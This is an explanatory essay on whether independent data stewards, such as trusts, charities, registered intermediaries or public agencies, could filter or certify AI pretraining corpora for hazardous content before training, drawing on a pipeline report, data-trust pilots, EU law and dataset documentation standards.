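# Third-party data stewards and the safety filtering of AI training data before training

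## How training data reaches a model and where an outside check could sit

Pretraining is the first and longest stage in building a modern AI model. In this stage, the model learns to predict the material in a very large collection of text, images or biological sequences, called the corpus. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts that material well. Later stages, called post-training, teach the model to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that the scale of web data makes pretraining hard to curate and control.

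Most developers choose and clean their training corpus themselves. A data steward would be a body independent of the developer that takes over part of this work or checks it. Stewards could take several legal forms, including a data trust, in which trustees manage data for named beneficiaries. A pre-training check is an outside examination that a corpus must pass before training starts.

Data is worth checking before training because a trained model is hard to repair. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in August 2025 that "unlearning" methods can have difficulty removing harmful information from a trained model without damaging its other abilities. The alternative is to change the data and retrain from scratch. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use AI safety methods, says only well-resourced actors with access to the whole training pipeline can do this. The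 paper also claims that a model cannot produce information absent from pretraining unless someone supplies it in later training or in the prompt. This is slightly too strong, since a capable model can sometimes infer a missing fact from related ones, but it explains why filtering attracts people who worry about misuse.

### From web page to training run

*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) sorts the people and companies who handle training data into data producers, who write or film the material; aggregators, who gather it; processors, who clean it; vendors, who sell it; model developers; and evaluators, who test the models. One company can have several of these roles. The paper lists Google as an aggregator and, through Google DeepMind, as a processor and developer.

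Collection begins with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves each page it reaches. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, publishes its crawls for anyone to use. A forum post, *Is there a safe version of the common crawl*, puts that archive at about 400 terabytes. Vendors sell other crawls and license archives of pictures or news. Open-corpus projects clean public crawls and publish the result. After that, developers usually do the remaining work inside their own companies.

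Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes one such pipeline in detail. Reflection builds open models, and Beam is its first. Text volumes in the table are in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. The web figures for the steps from near-duplicate removal to the quality classifiers cover only English pages. The company processed pages in other languages separately.

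| Step | What happens | Reflection's figures for Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Crawlers and vendors supply raw pages | 245 billion web pages |
| Extraction and exact duplicates | A parser strips out layout and keeps the text; software drops identical copies | 97 billion documents left |
| Near-duplicates | Software drops documents that are almost the same | 111.0 trillion tokens cut to 52.7 trillion |
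| Quality rules | Simple tests, such as document length, remove junk | 19.5 trillion left |
| Quality classifiers | Small models score documents, and low scorers go | 9.7 trillion left |
| Safety filtering | Filters remove or redact personal data and sexual content | No volumes given |
| Mixing | The team combines web text with code, scientific documents and other sources | 13.7 trillion distinct tokens |
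| Training | The model reads the mixture, with some repetition | 23.8 trillion tokens |

Reflection found identical copies by computing each document's hash, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical text. About one in eleven tokens of the web text that entered near-duplicate removal remained after quality filtering.

Quality filtering can affect safety even when nobody intends it to. Reflection found that the standard rules for cleaning web text would have removed 80–88% of the mathematics, code and science in its final web collections, roughly 1.8 trillion tokens, so it built separate filters to keep that material. These filters make for a better technical model, but they also keep the kind of text most likely to contain hazardous technical detail. A steward would want to check that text first.

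English web pages supplied only 35% of Beam's training data. Code made up another 35%, and science and mathematics 24%, much of it from PDF files that Reflection converted to text with recognition software. A steward who cleaned only Common Crawl would miss the code repositories and the PDFs. Reflection also sorted the English web pages into twenty quality tiers and used the better ones up to about twice, so a list of files alone would not show how often the model was trained on each page.

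### How to read a filter's error rates

Most filters rely on a blocklist or a classifier. A blocklist is a list of terms or sources that get a document removed or examined further. A classifier is a model that scores how likely each document is to belong to an unwanted category. Two numbers describe how well either one works. Recall is the share of unwanted items the filter catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags.

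The Beam report contains a good example, although its detector looks only for defective pages, on which the text-recognition software got stuck and repeated itself. Reflection measured a recall of 92.0% for the detector and a false positive rate of 0.06% on clean pages. If a filter for hazardous documents did equally well on Beam's 97 billion web documents, and one document in 100,000 was hazardous, it would catch about 892,000 hazardous documents and miss about 78,000. It would also flag some 58 million harmless ones, or 65 for every hazardous document caught.

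A developer could delete all 58 million flagged documents and lose well under a tenth of a percent of the collection. The loss would matter more if the false alarms clustered in one field, such as virology, because the model would miss ordinary knowledge of that field. An outside inspector who wants people to read what the filter flagged would have too many documents to review.

How much a missed document matters depends on how the developer releases the model. Anyone can download and alter the parameters of an open-weight model. Users can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, and a modest amount of fine-tuning can often remove the refusals that a developer added in post-training. Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to restore a capability that a safeguard removed. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the British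 government's AI Security Institute, describes stringent filtering of pretraining data as one of the most promising safeguards for open-weight models, because undoing it often takes significantly more computation than undoing post-training. However, the institute's own tests on protein models showed that filtering is not necessarily durable.

### What developers disclose, and what nobody outside can confirm

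The institute also observes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights. That decision is irreversible because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, yet outsiders have to take the claim about filtering largely on trust.

Filtering training data is now a common safety measure. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey of current practice published by the research organisation GovAI in August 2026, lists filtering before training as one of five safeguards, alongside post-training, monitoring, access control and evaluations before deployment. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) describes it as one of the most common safeguards for open-weight language models. Anthropic has described an experiment in which it used a classifier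 to find and remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data.

Public detail about data filtering is scarce. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien remarked on how little the developers of open models had published about data filtering. O'Brien co-authored *Deep Ignorance* (2025), whose filter for biological hazards used less than 1% of the computation that training needed, so the expense of filtering is a weak reason for publishing so little about it.

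Reflection's account of Beam, its open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, shows what a fairly forthcoming developer discloses in late 2026. It devotes one paragraph to safety filtering of the pretraining corpus. The company removed duplicates to reduce memorisation, filtered out sexual content and unneeded categories of personal data, and scrubbed sensitive personal identifiers. It plans to add detection tailored to individual harms for future models, so Beam probably had no pretraining filter aimed specifically at biological or chemical weapons. Reflection rated the model's contribution to those risks as limited, but based this on tests of the finished model against comparable open ones.

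The same report gives precision and recall for a blank-page detector, but its paragraph on safety filtering gives no error rates, thresholds or count of documents removed. A reader cannot work out how much personal data got through the filters. A reader also cannot confirm that the filters ran over every source, including the crawls from other companies, or that the files that passed are the ones used to train the model.

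No outside body is publicly known to perform a full pre-training check for a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable models. Reflection lists outside testing of Beam by the firms Gray Swan and Irregular, among others, but this testing covered the finished model, including its resistance to manipulation and its skill at cyberattacks. GovAI's five safeguards do not include an independent examination of the training data either. A confidential arrangement could exist, but it would give the public no assurance.

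### Three roles for a steward

A steward could enter the supply chain as a curator, who supplies a cleaned corpus; a certifier, who inspects a corpus the developer has assembled; or a custodian, who holds restricted data and controls its use. Each role has a partial precedent, but all of these grew out of concern about copyright and licences, and none involved screening for hazardous content.

The best example of a curator's work is the Common Pile, an 8-terabyte corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text that the non-profit research group EleutherAI assembled with universities and other partners. In *Building Public Data for LLMs*, Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, describes how more than 20 researchers worked on it for over two years. They wanted every document to carry a record of its owner, its licence and a link to the original. Automated tools for detecting licences proved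 unreliable, so people audited the material. The audits became far more reliable when the team asked reviewers to find a reason to disqualify a source instead of asking whether it was usable. On YouTube, users wrongly mark television clips and whole anime episodes as free to reuse, so the team accepted only videos from over 1,000 channels it had picked by hand, and dropped a whole channel if one video was a problem.

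Seven-billion-parameter models trained on the Common Pile matched or beat others with similar training. But those runs used one to two trillion tokens, compared with Beam's 23.8 trillion. So careful curation by outsiders works at perhaps a tenth of the scale that a large developer now uses.

The closest precedent for the certifier is an audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, which traces where datasets come from. It examined datasets on Hugging Face, GitHub and Papers with Code, three sites where researchers share their work. According to Biderman, it found licence information missing or wrong for the vast majority. The auditors looked at public data after publication and could not stop anyone from using it. A certifier of training data would do best to check the data after mixing and immediately before training. There is far less to read at that point, 13.7 trillion distinct tokens in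 Beam's case, and it is what the model will learn from. However, the developer would have to give an outsider access to one of its most valuable assets. The certificate also would not cover data the developer adds afterwards, and Reflection put Beam through two further rounds of training on other material before post-training began.

Harvard comes closest to acting as a custodian, with its Institutional Books collection. Every book in it is in the public domain, but Harvard releases the collection under a restricted-use licence and so keeps some control over how people use it. Such a licence binds only those who accept it and does not prevent copies from reaching others. A custodian of dangerous material would need stronger controls, such as letting developers use the data only on the custodian's own machines.

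### The case for governing data, and why chips are easier

Hausenloy and colleagues make the broadest argument for outside control at this stage. Governments that want to limit dangerous AI have mostly focused on computing hardware, through export controls and thresholds on training size, or on evaluations of finished models. Hardware rules affect how much training a developer can do, but not what the model learns. Evaluations come after training and can miss capabilities. Data rules could remove the harmful content itself and apply at several points in the supply chain.

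Hausenloy and colleagues also argue from scarcity. They cite one estimate that developers could exhaust suitable public text between 2026 and 2032, which would give whoever controls good data power over further growth. Beam offers only mixed support for this argument. Reflection ran short enough of high-quality text to repeat it, 1.7 times on average, but was then able to finish the training run without a new supplier. Hausenloy and colleagues also expect that synthetic data, which a developer can generate in private with another model, could eventually weaken the whole approach.

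They are frank about the other difficulties too, and name five properties that make data hard to control:

- It is non-rival: one developer's use leaves just as much for everyone else.
- It is hard to exclude people from, especially once it is online.
- Anyone can copy it perfectly at almost no cost.
- It is open to attack, because outsiders can plant material on sites that crawlers visit.
- It is easy to hide, since storing and moving it takes little equipment.

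Training data is much easier to hide than the hardware used to train on it. The whole Common Pile would fit on a single large hard drive, whereas pretraining Beam occupied 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for almost four weeks, and a government can find a building that holds that many. Certifying a clean corpus therefore does not stop a developer from training on an unfiltered copy, and a steward's custody is most useful for data that nobody has yet released.

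Hausenloy and colleagues recommend five measures. People who write dangerous documents would embed canary tokens, unique strings that developers must search for so they can exclude those documents. Developers and vendors above a certain size would disclose their datasets to an outside auditor. Vendors would verify who their customers are. Developers would guard their data as closely as their models' parameters. Developers would also have to filter harmful content before training, using criteria written by government safety agencies, and auditors with access would verify that the filters work. This filtering requirement is very nearly a pre-training check, but the proposed timetable puts it last, to follow only if canary tokens and disclosure are not enough.

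It would be hard to agree on what to remove. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that a developer might want to delete racist text, but a model may need to see some of it to recognise racism. They decline to impose one definition and instead want developers to report their choices publicly. Public reporting may be enough for offensive speech, where reasonable people differ, but it is less useful to an auditor who must pass or fail a corpus for biological hazards, because the filtering rule as described specifies neither a minimum recall nor a way to measure it.

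## Choosing a legal form for the steward: what data-trust experiments showed

A data steward's legal form determines whose interests it must serve and who can intervene if it fails. The best-known form is the data trust, and governments, companies and researchers have tried versions of it since 2018, mostly for health, city and environmental data. Two groups of researchers have designed stewards for text used to train language models.

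### How a trust works and why data fits it awkwardly

In English law, a trust separates control of property from the right to benefit from it. A settlor transfers property to a trustee, who becomes its legal owner but must manage it for the beneficiaries. For example, a grandmother might transfer a house to her solicitor to hold for her grandchildren. The solicitor could let or sell the house, but only for the grandchildren's benefit. Under this duty of loyalty, the trustee must act in the beneficiaries' interests alone, avoid conflicts of interest and take no profit unless the trust deed allows it. Beneficiaries can sue a trustee who breaches the duty, and a court can appoint a replacement.

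The main attraction of trusts for data is the trustee's duty of loyalty. A trustee must put the beneficiaries first, even in situations the deed did not foresee, while a company that holds data under a contract owes its customers little beyond the agreed terms. Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence proposed that people pool their legal rights over personal data and have trustees exercise those rights for them. Element AI, a Canadian company, discussed this "bottom-up" approach in a white paper on data trusts.

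Data fits awkwardly into a legal trust. A trust needs property, and English courts have generally declined to treat information as property. Trustees can hold a copyright, a contractual right or a disk full of files, but it is doubtful whether they can hold the facts in those files. Trustees also have weaker control over data, because a trustee who holds one copy of a web page cannot stop anyone from using another. One person's data often concerns other people too. A genetic profile, for example, reveals something about relatives who never joined the trust.

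Another problem for a safety steward is that a private trust needs identifiable beneficiaries. English law usually treats a trust for an abstract purpose as void unless the purpose is charitable. Keeping weapons knowledge out of AI models is an abstract purpose, so the trust would have to qualify as a charity. The Attorney General or the charity regulator could then enforce it, but the people at risk generally could not. Many countries outside the common-law tradition have no close equivalent of the trust.

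People often use the term "data trust" loosely. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, defines a data trust as a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data, and says that existing legal structures can do this. A data trust in this sense could be a company, a cooperative or a charity.

### Who can dismiss the steward, sue it or be refused by it

Members own a cooperative and elect its board. A contract-based intermediary is a company that acts between data holders and users on agreed terms. A charity or foundation pursues a public purpose set out in its constitution, and a public agency gets its powers from statute. The table gives the usual position in English law, though a body's own constitution can change much of it.

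| Form | Who can dismiss the steward | Who can sue it | Can it refuse a developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Anyone to whom the deed gives that power, or a court | The beneficiaries | Yes, and it must if supplying the developer would harm the beneficiaries |
| Cooperative | The members, by vote | Members, to enforce its rules | Yes, unless developers hold enough of the votes |
| Contract-based intermediary | Customers, by ending the contract | Usually only the other parties to the contract | Only as far as its contracts and any regulator allow |
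| Charity or foundation | Its board or members, or the regulator in serious cases | Mainly the regulator or the Attorney General | Yes, where refusal serves its purpose |
| Public agency | Ministers or the legislature, as the statute provides | Anyone with a sufficient interest, through judicial review | Only on grounds in its statute, but a refusal can bind the developer |

A certifier under an ordinary contract is the easiest to set up, but the developer can dismiss it for being strict. A fixed term and a right to publish refusals would reduce that problem. A cooperative of developers would have the expertise and the money, but the companies it inspects would elect its board. Charities and trusts are more independent, but a developer who dislikes their decision can do without them. Only a public agency, or a private body with statutory powers, can enforce a refusal.

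### Trials in Britain and Toronto

The ODI ran three pilots from December 2018 to 31 March 2019. The British government's Office for AI paid for two, on the illegal wildlife trade and on food waste. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, paid for the third, on public services in the London borough of Greenwich. In each, the ODI examined whether a data trust could increase access to data while keeping the trust of the people and organisations involved.

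The pilots differed considerably. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the wildlife pilot explored how to make video and audio recordings from the wild more accessible, and the ODI ran the food-waste pilot with the not-for-profit WRAP. The London pilot looked at commercially sensitive information about parking spaces, car clubs and electric vehicle charging points, and at energy use in social housing.

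The ODI reported huge demand from organisations around the world to explore data trusts. It concluded that a trust could help where the parties' interests conflict. In the wildlife pilot, for example, academics were collecting data for research, while software developers wanted to use it to build anti-trafficking tools. Involve's *Designing decision making processes for data trusts*, which draws on the same pilots, suggests that trusts may be most valuable when there are many data providers, many possible uses and different views about which uses are acceptable; training data meets all three conditions.

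Despite the enthusiasm for exploring trusts, the four months of work produced research and recommendations but no operating trust. The wildlife partners were still looking for money to set one up. Jeni Tennison, then the ODI's chief executive, said that people needed to understand more about how to monitor, audit and regulate data trusts. A safety steward would need answers to the same questions.

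Toronto's experiment was larger and more controversial. In 2017 Waterfront Toronto, the public body redeveloping the city's lakeshore, chose Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, to plan a new district full of sensors. Sidewalk Labs committed 50 million US dollars to the planning. From 2018 it proposed an Urban Data Trust, which would decide whether organisations, including Sidewalk Labs, could collect and use data from the district's streets and other shared spaces. The proposed body was not legally a trust, so residents would not have had a beneficiary's right to sue.

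Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, resigned as an adviser to the project in October 2018 because Sidewalk Labs would not guarantee that other companies would remove identifying details when collecting data. A year later, Waterfront Toronto and Sidewalk Labs agreed to drop the Urban Data Trust and leave oversight to public authorities. In May 2020 Sidewalk Labs abandoned the whole project, citing economic uncertainty during the pandemic. The episode shows how hard it is for a company to win public confidence in a watchdog it designed for itself, and an AI developer that set up its own data steward could expect the same suspicion. The trust never made a decision, so it provides no evidence about how well such a body would judge requests.

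Lawrence and Delacroix went on to lead the Data Trusts Initiative, a British research programme with philanthropic funding. In 2022 it backed three pilots: one for residents of Brixham, a town in Devon; one for a study of the health of children born in Scotland; and one for patient records at family doctors. The initiative is also listed with the ODI among the organisations behind an interim report on data trusts for climate work, published by the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). These projects came closer to the original idea of people pooling rights over data about themselves, but none has become a supplier or inspector of AI training data.

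### Europe's registered intermediaries

The European Union regulated intermediaries by statute. Its Data Governance Act of 2022 created two kinds of registered body. Data intermediation services connect people and companies that hold data with others who want to use it. Data altruism organisations collect data that people or companies donate for purposes such as medical research.

An intermediary must be neutral. It may charge for its service but may not sell the data or use it to develop its own products, according to the European Commission. It must provide the service through a separate legal entity, and its prices may not depend on whether a customer buys its other services. A data altruism organisation must be not-for-profit and legally independent, according to *Registration of a data altruism organisation in the Austrian register*, a page on USP, the Austrian government's business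 portal.

Few organisations have registered. In May 2026 the European Commission's register listed 33 intermediation services in eight countries, 22 of them in France and the Netherlands. The Commission had expected 100 to 150 across the EU. According to the Commission, the altruism register listed only one organisation in March 2025, Datalog, a Barcelona association that collects data about cities. Datalog also offers a secure research environment where researchers can work with data but cannot take it away.

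In a staff document on revising the law, the European Commission blames the low numbers partly on governments that were slow to appoint supervisors. The Commission opened proceedings against 18 member states in May 2024, and six still had no notified authority in November 2025. The rules are also expensive to follow. Half of the respondents at a meeting of the EU's data innovation board found the requirement for a separate legal entity especially burdensome. Intermediaries complained that they could not make the data more valuable by enriching it or analysing it across sectors. The neutrality that makes them trustworthy rules out most of the ways they could earn income.

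These rules have another drawback for a safety steward. According to the Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), an intermediary may organise, convert or anonymise data only if the person or company supplying it has requested or approved this. It must also offer fair terms to all users. An intermediary could therefore run a hazard filter on a publisher's data only if the publisher agreed. The fair-terms requirement would also make it risky to turn away one developer on safety grounds while serving its competitors.

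In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would merge the Data Governance Act into another EU law, the Data Act, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The law firm Taylor Wessing says registration would become voluntary for intermediaries, and only those on the register could use the EU's label and logo. The digital-rights network EDRi objects to this change in *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis*. It argues that mandatory registration was supposed to back the trust label with enforceable obligations, and that the new system risks becoming nominal.

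Parliament may restore some of the controls. Its legal affairs committee called for stronger safeguards on neutrality, registration and supervision (JURI Committee, 2026). A joint draft report from the civil liberties and industry committees contains new rules on intermediation (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). The member states announced their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Final talks can start once Parliament has agreed its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), which Rudl expects it to do in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The 2022 Act still applies in the meantime.

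### BigScience's network of data hosts

BigScience was a year-long research workshop with more than 1,000 participants from 60 countries, who trained an open multilingual language model called BLOOM. Its data-governance group wanted an alternative both to keeping training data secret and to releasing all of it for anyone to copy. Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*, set out the result, a network with six roles:

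- Rights-holders, such as authors and the people whom a text describes, decide whether to share their data.
- Providers, such as publishers and archives, bring data into the network.
- Hosts store the data and control access to it.
- Modelers request data to train or study models.
- A Data Stewardship Organization brings all the parties together and maintains common tools and standard licences.
- Helpers, including lawyers and advocacy groups, advise on legal rights and represent communities that the technology affects.

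Contracts govern the network. A provider licenses data to a host and can set conditions, such as research use only. The host must then write those conditions into its own agreement with each modeler, a requirement the designers call "flow-down". The host may also add other conditions. Modelers may not redistribute the data.

The system also lets people who find their private information or commercial property in a collection ask the host to delete it. Modelers could still train on old copies, so the contract can require them to fetch a fresh version after a fixed period. This keeps the deleted material out of later models, but does not remove it from models already trained on the old version.

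Jernite and colleagues wanted hosts in many regions, so that a person asking for deletion would deal with an institution whose laws and idea of a legitimate request were similar to their own. The central organisation would supply a licence template to providers without lawyers, and sort custom licences into categories so that a host could combine data from several sources without breaking anyone's terms. It would not sign any data agreements itself.

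The network's bargaining power would have come from material whose owners would not release it openly. A newspaper or archive might agree to supply material to a host that enforced its conditions, and a modeler who wanted the material would have to accept those conditions. Providers could get something in return, such as a cleaned copy of their own data. The network would have had no such power over modelers using text that anyone could collect from the web.

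BigScience finished its model before it had finished setting up its data steward. In June 2022, Jernite, Pai and colleagues wrote in *Social Context of LLMs* that they were still building the organisation. By then the project had assembled its corpus, ROOTS, from about 250 sources. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the model, presents international governance as a long-term goal and directs readers who want ROOTS to BigScience's page on Hugging Face. That platform can restrict who downloads a dataset, but Jernite and colleagues had concluded that public repositories like it could not provide the oversight they wanted. No network of regional hosts is publicly known to have taken over the corpus.

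The contracts are still useful as a model. But even a non-commercial project whose members cared a great deal about governance went ahead before the governing body existed, and a company racing competitors would be less likely to wait.

### A public trust that would license the web

In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) proposed a much more powerful body, a national trust, probably in the United States or Britain. It would collect text, pictures and code that the public created and license them to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. The paper argued that AI companies profit from this material while the public suffers harms such as unemployment and a decline in the websites that supplied it.

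The trust would crawl the web continually, perhaps starting from Common Crawl. It would also seek data that crawlers cannot reach, such as user data at large technology companies. Users could choose to transfer their data, or the government could require companies to hand it over. The trust would also collect the ratings and examples that paid workers produce for post-training. *Reclaiming the digital commons* (Chan and Bradley, 2023), a shorter account, adds material from the BBC and the British Library.

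Part of the revenue would go to people whose work the models use or replace. For example, a royalty on an image generator could fund grants to artists. Chan and colleagues compare this to a Canadian levy on blank recording media that pays musicians. Chan and Bradley also suggest a "Digital Commons Dividend" for the general public.

The design includes safety filtering, though not as its main purpose. The trust would look for poisoned data, personal information and illicit material, and would document and justify its important decisions. Where possible, it would move data that poses safety risks out of the main training set. It might keep this data, because developers may need violent images, for instance, to build a filter that recognises them. A diverse panel of experts would carry out or supervise the sorting.

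The difficulty is getting developers to use it. Chan and colleagues considered a ban on crawling infeasible, and harmful to researchers and archivists, so they looked for other sources of bargaining power:

- A law could require the trust's authorisation before anyone trains a commercial model on data from the web.
- The trust could certify developers who use only its data, much as Fair Trade labels certify coffee. This works only if customers notice the label, care about it and spend enough to cover the cost of compliance.
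- The trust could save developers the work of collecting and cleaning data, and reduce their liability for harms that someone traces back to it.
- The law could allow the trust to license web pages that carry no open licence, which is most of them.

Only the legal requirement would compel a reluctant developer to cooperate. Developers have little need for a trust's crawl while Common Crawl gives a similar one away, and large developers already have their own cleaning pipelines. Permission to use copyrighted pages would be worth more, but only if courts or legislatures first decide that developers need it. A trust that controlled only a web crawl would also have no say over the code and PDFs in a corpus like Beam's.

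Chan and colleagues discuss several weaknesses of their proposal. Synthetic data could reduce developers' need for human-made work, so they suggest setting up the trust early. Companies could lobby the government or corrupt board members. A government that paid for the trust could pressure it to release private data for an intelligence agency's model, or to remove inconvenient facts from the corpus. They recommend making the trust independent, like a central bank, and setting aside some of the royalties for its running costs. They also propose technical checks that a developer used only the trust's data, but acknowledge that these are expensive and unreliable.

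No government is publicly known to have set up such a trust. Chan and colleagues recognised that it would need substantial political will, and their plan would require a legislature to create an authority, a royalty and a technical inspectorate at once. A law requiring only an inspection of the corpus would be a smaller step.

### Whether the lessons carry over to safety

Most of these arrangements were meant to protect or reward the people who supplied the data or were described in it. A filter for hazardous content protects a different group, the people someone might harm with a model's help.

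Suppose a corpus contains a paper on how to make a virus spread more easily. Its authors hold the rights and probably want as many readers as possible, so in BigScience's network no rights-holder would ask for its removal. A host could decline to store it, and the advocacy groups could object on behalf of the public, since the project's values include a general principle of doing no harm. But the central organisation is not a party to the contracts and could not force a host to act.

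The duty of loyalty could even work against the filter. If the virologists were beneficiaries of a trust that paid royalties, removing their paper would cost them money to protect strangers. The trustees could safely remove it only if the trust deed allowed them to. This is a serious objection to copying the trusts in which people pool rights over their own data. The objection is weaker for Chan and colleagues' public trust, whose beneficiaries are the general public, although that trust would still earn less if filtering made the data less attractive to developers.

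A person who finds their own address in a dataset can report it, and BigScience's removal process depends on such reports. Potential victims of a biological attack have no comparable way to discover that a private corpus contains a dangerous protocol. A safety steward therefore has to search for such material itself, and somebody with access to the data has to check the steward's work, because the people it protects cannot tell whether it is doing its job.

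The experiments' goals also limit what can be learned from them. The ODI's pilots, the EU's registers and BigScience were all meant to make more data available under acceptable conditions, but a hazard filter has to withhold some data. An intermediary that depends on a growing volume of exchanges would be poorly placed to withhold data, even if it were neutral between its customers.

Chan and colleagues gave low priority to open-source developers because they expected the most powerful models to remain in private hands and wanted to correct an imbalance of commercial power. The priorities should be different for safety, because releasing an open-weight model is irreversible. A steward that relied only on royalty agreements for its authority could not constrain a developer that gave its model away.

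Some of the legal tools are still worth reusing. Flow-down contracts would suit a custodian of dangerous biological data, because each recipient would have to impose the same restrictions on anyone it shared the data with. The EU's separation rule would prevent a certifier from also selling training data to the companies it inspects. Chan and Bradley cite UK Biobank, which manages health data from more than 500,000 volunteers, as an example of a data trust, although it is legally a charitable company. It can set conditions because researchers cannot get the same collection from a public crawl. A custodian of unreleased hazardous data would have the same advantage.

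A charity whose stated purposes include public safety looks more suitable for a voluntary certifier than a trust for the people who supplied the data. The charity could refuse to certify a corpus without breaching a duty to beneficiaries, and its contracts could give it the right to publish the refusal. A charity regulator could intervene if the board neglected its purpose, but these regulators rarely have the expertise to judge a filter for biological hazards, so the charity would also need outside technical review. A compulsory check would need a public agency or a private body with statutory powers, because a charity cannot stop a training run by a developer that never asked for its approval.

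## Documenting a corpus so that someone else can check it

A certifier has to start from the developer's own records, which need to show where the documents came from, which filters ran over them and how well those filters worked. Researchers and industry groups have published several standards for documenting datasets, and the European Union and California now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. These standards and laws mostly address bias, privacy, copyright and reproducibility, so they have no obvious place to describe a filter that removes hazardous content.

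### What the documentation standards cover

Many later standards build on *Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2018 proposal by Timnit Gebru and colleagues. A datasheet is a long questionnaire that a dataset's creators fill in about its motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. The questions on processing include whether the creators kept the raw data and whether others can get the cleaning software. With the raw data and the software, a certifier could rerun the filter and compare the results.

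Dataset cards are a shorter form, usually a structured text file that a site such as Hugging Face displays beside the data, according to ZeroEntropy's *Dataset Cards*. The template in Google Research's *The Data Cards Playbook* has fields for the dataset's size, its labels and its "sensitivity", whose options include user content and user activity. The sensitivity field concerns the people whose data it is, so a protocol for growing a virus could be very dangerous without counting as sensitive.

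MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, maintains Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets. The *Croissant Format Specification* (MLCommons, 2026) requires every description to give the dataset's name, licence, creator, publication date and files. It recommends adding a version number and, for versioned datasets, a hash for each file. Since version 1.1, released in January 2026, creators can also attach provenance records, which can show which earlier dataset a file came from, what was done to it, when, and with which program.

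Croissant is the best existing base for a certificate because its hashes tie a statement to exact files. For "live" datasets, which keep growing, MLCommons recommends leaving out hashes for files that will change and keeping the same version number when the only change is newer data. A certifier should therefore accept only a frozen copy, since a live web corpus could pick up hazardous pages after an inspection and still carry the version number that the inspector approved.

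MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) adds 20 responsible-AI fields to Croissant. It places filtering in a free-text description of preprocessing and gives the removal of incomplete entries as its example. The fields listed under "AI safety and fairness" cover social impact, biases, limitations and intended uses. A developer could write only "we removed harmful content" in the preprocessing field.

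The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, wrote its standards for businesses that buy and exchange data. American Express, Pfizer and Walmart were among the 19 members that drafted version 1.0.0, published in July 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists the eight areas the standards cover: source, lineage, legal rights, privacy and protection, recency, data type, intended use and restrictions. A filter would appear under lineage, the history of what people have done to the data. OASIS (2025), a standards organisation, announced a committee to turn this work into a formal technical standard. The committee invited comments on a draft until 12 June 2026, according to OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026).

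The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and non-profits, runs the Open Trusted Data Initiative. The initiative's draft specification sets criteria for datasets with open licences and clear provenance, which the group wants to collect in a catalogue. Contributors must describe their filtering methods and tools but may withhold proprietary details. The group also plans to look for inconsistencies between each dataset and its card, which is a small part of a certifier's job. The AI Alliance's *How We Process Datasets* lists planned filters for duplicates, personal data, copyrighted material, toxic content and benchmark questions, but none for hazardous technical content.

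None of these standards requires the details that a certifier would need to test a hazard filter:

- **The filter's version.** Two versions of a classifier can remove different documents.
- **The threshold.** This is the score at which the developer removes a document. Raising it lets more hazardous documents through but spares more harmless ones. Without it, a developer could measure recall at a strict setting and clean the corpus at a lenient one.
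- **The measured error rates.** Recall and the false positive rate mean little without a description of the test documents and who chose them.
- **The sources covered.** A developer may have filtered its web pages but not its code or PDFs.

A developer could put all of this in a free-text field, but software could not easily check or compare it. Publishing everything would also be risky. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers explain every filtering step and share their tools and code. This is good advice for most filters, but a reader could learn from a detailed blocklist for biological weapons which techniques experts consider most dangerous. A developer could give such a list to a certifier in confidence.

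### How well people document data in practice

The Data Provenance Initiative's 2023 audit covered more than 1,800 text datasets, mainly for fine-tuning. It found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%. A licence is one of the simplest facts to record about a dataset, and people have a legal reason to get it right.

Some of these mistakes are hard to avoid. Baack and colleagues point out that a crawler can easily detect a link to an open licence on a page, but cannot tell which item the licence covers, which might be only a borrowed photograph. Dolma, a large public corpus, has an open licence for the collection, so many people also believe that its contents are openly licensed, though not all of the documents are. A safety label on a whole corpus could mislead people in the same way if the developer had filtered only some of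 its sources.

Dataset cards are least complete in the sections that matter most for filtering. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 321 cards on Hugging Face. About two-thirds of the content was at least partly present in the sections on the dataset's description and structure, compared with 17% for how the creators made the dataset and 9% for considerations in using it.

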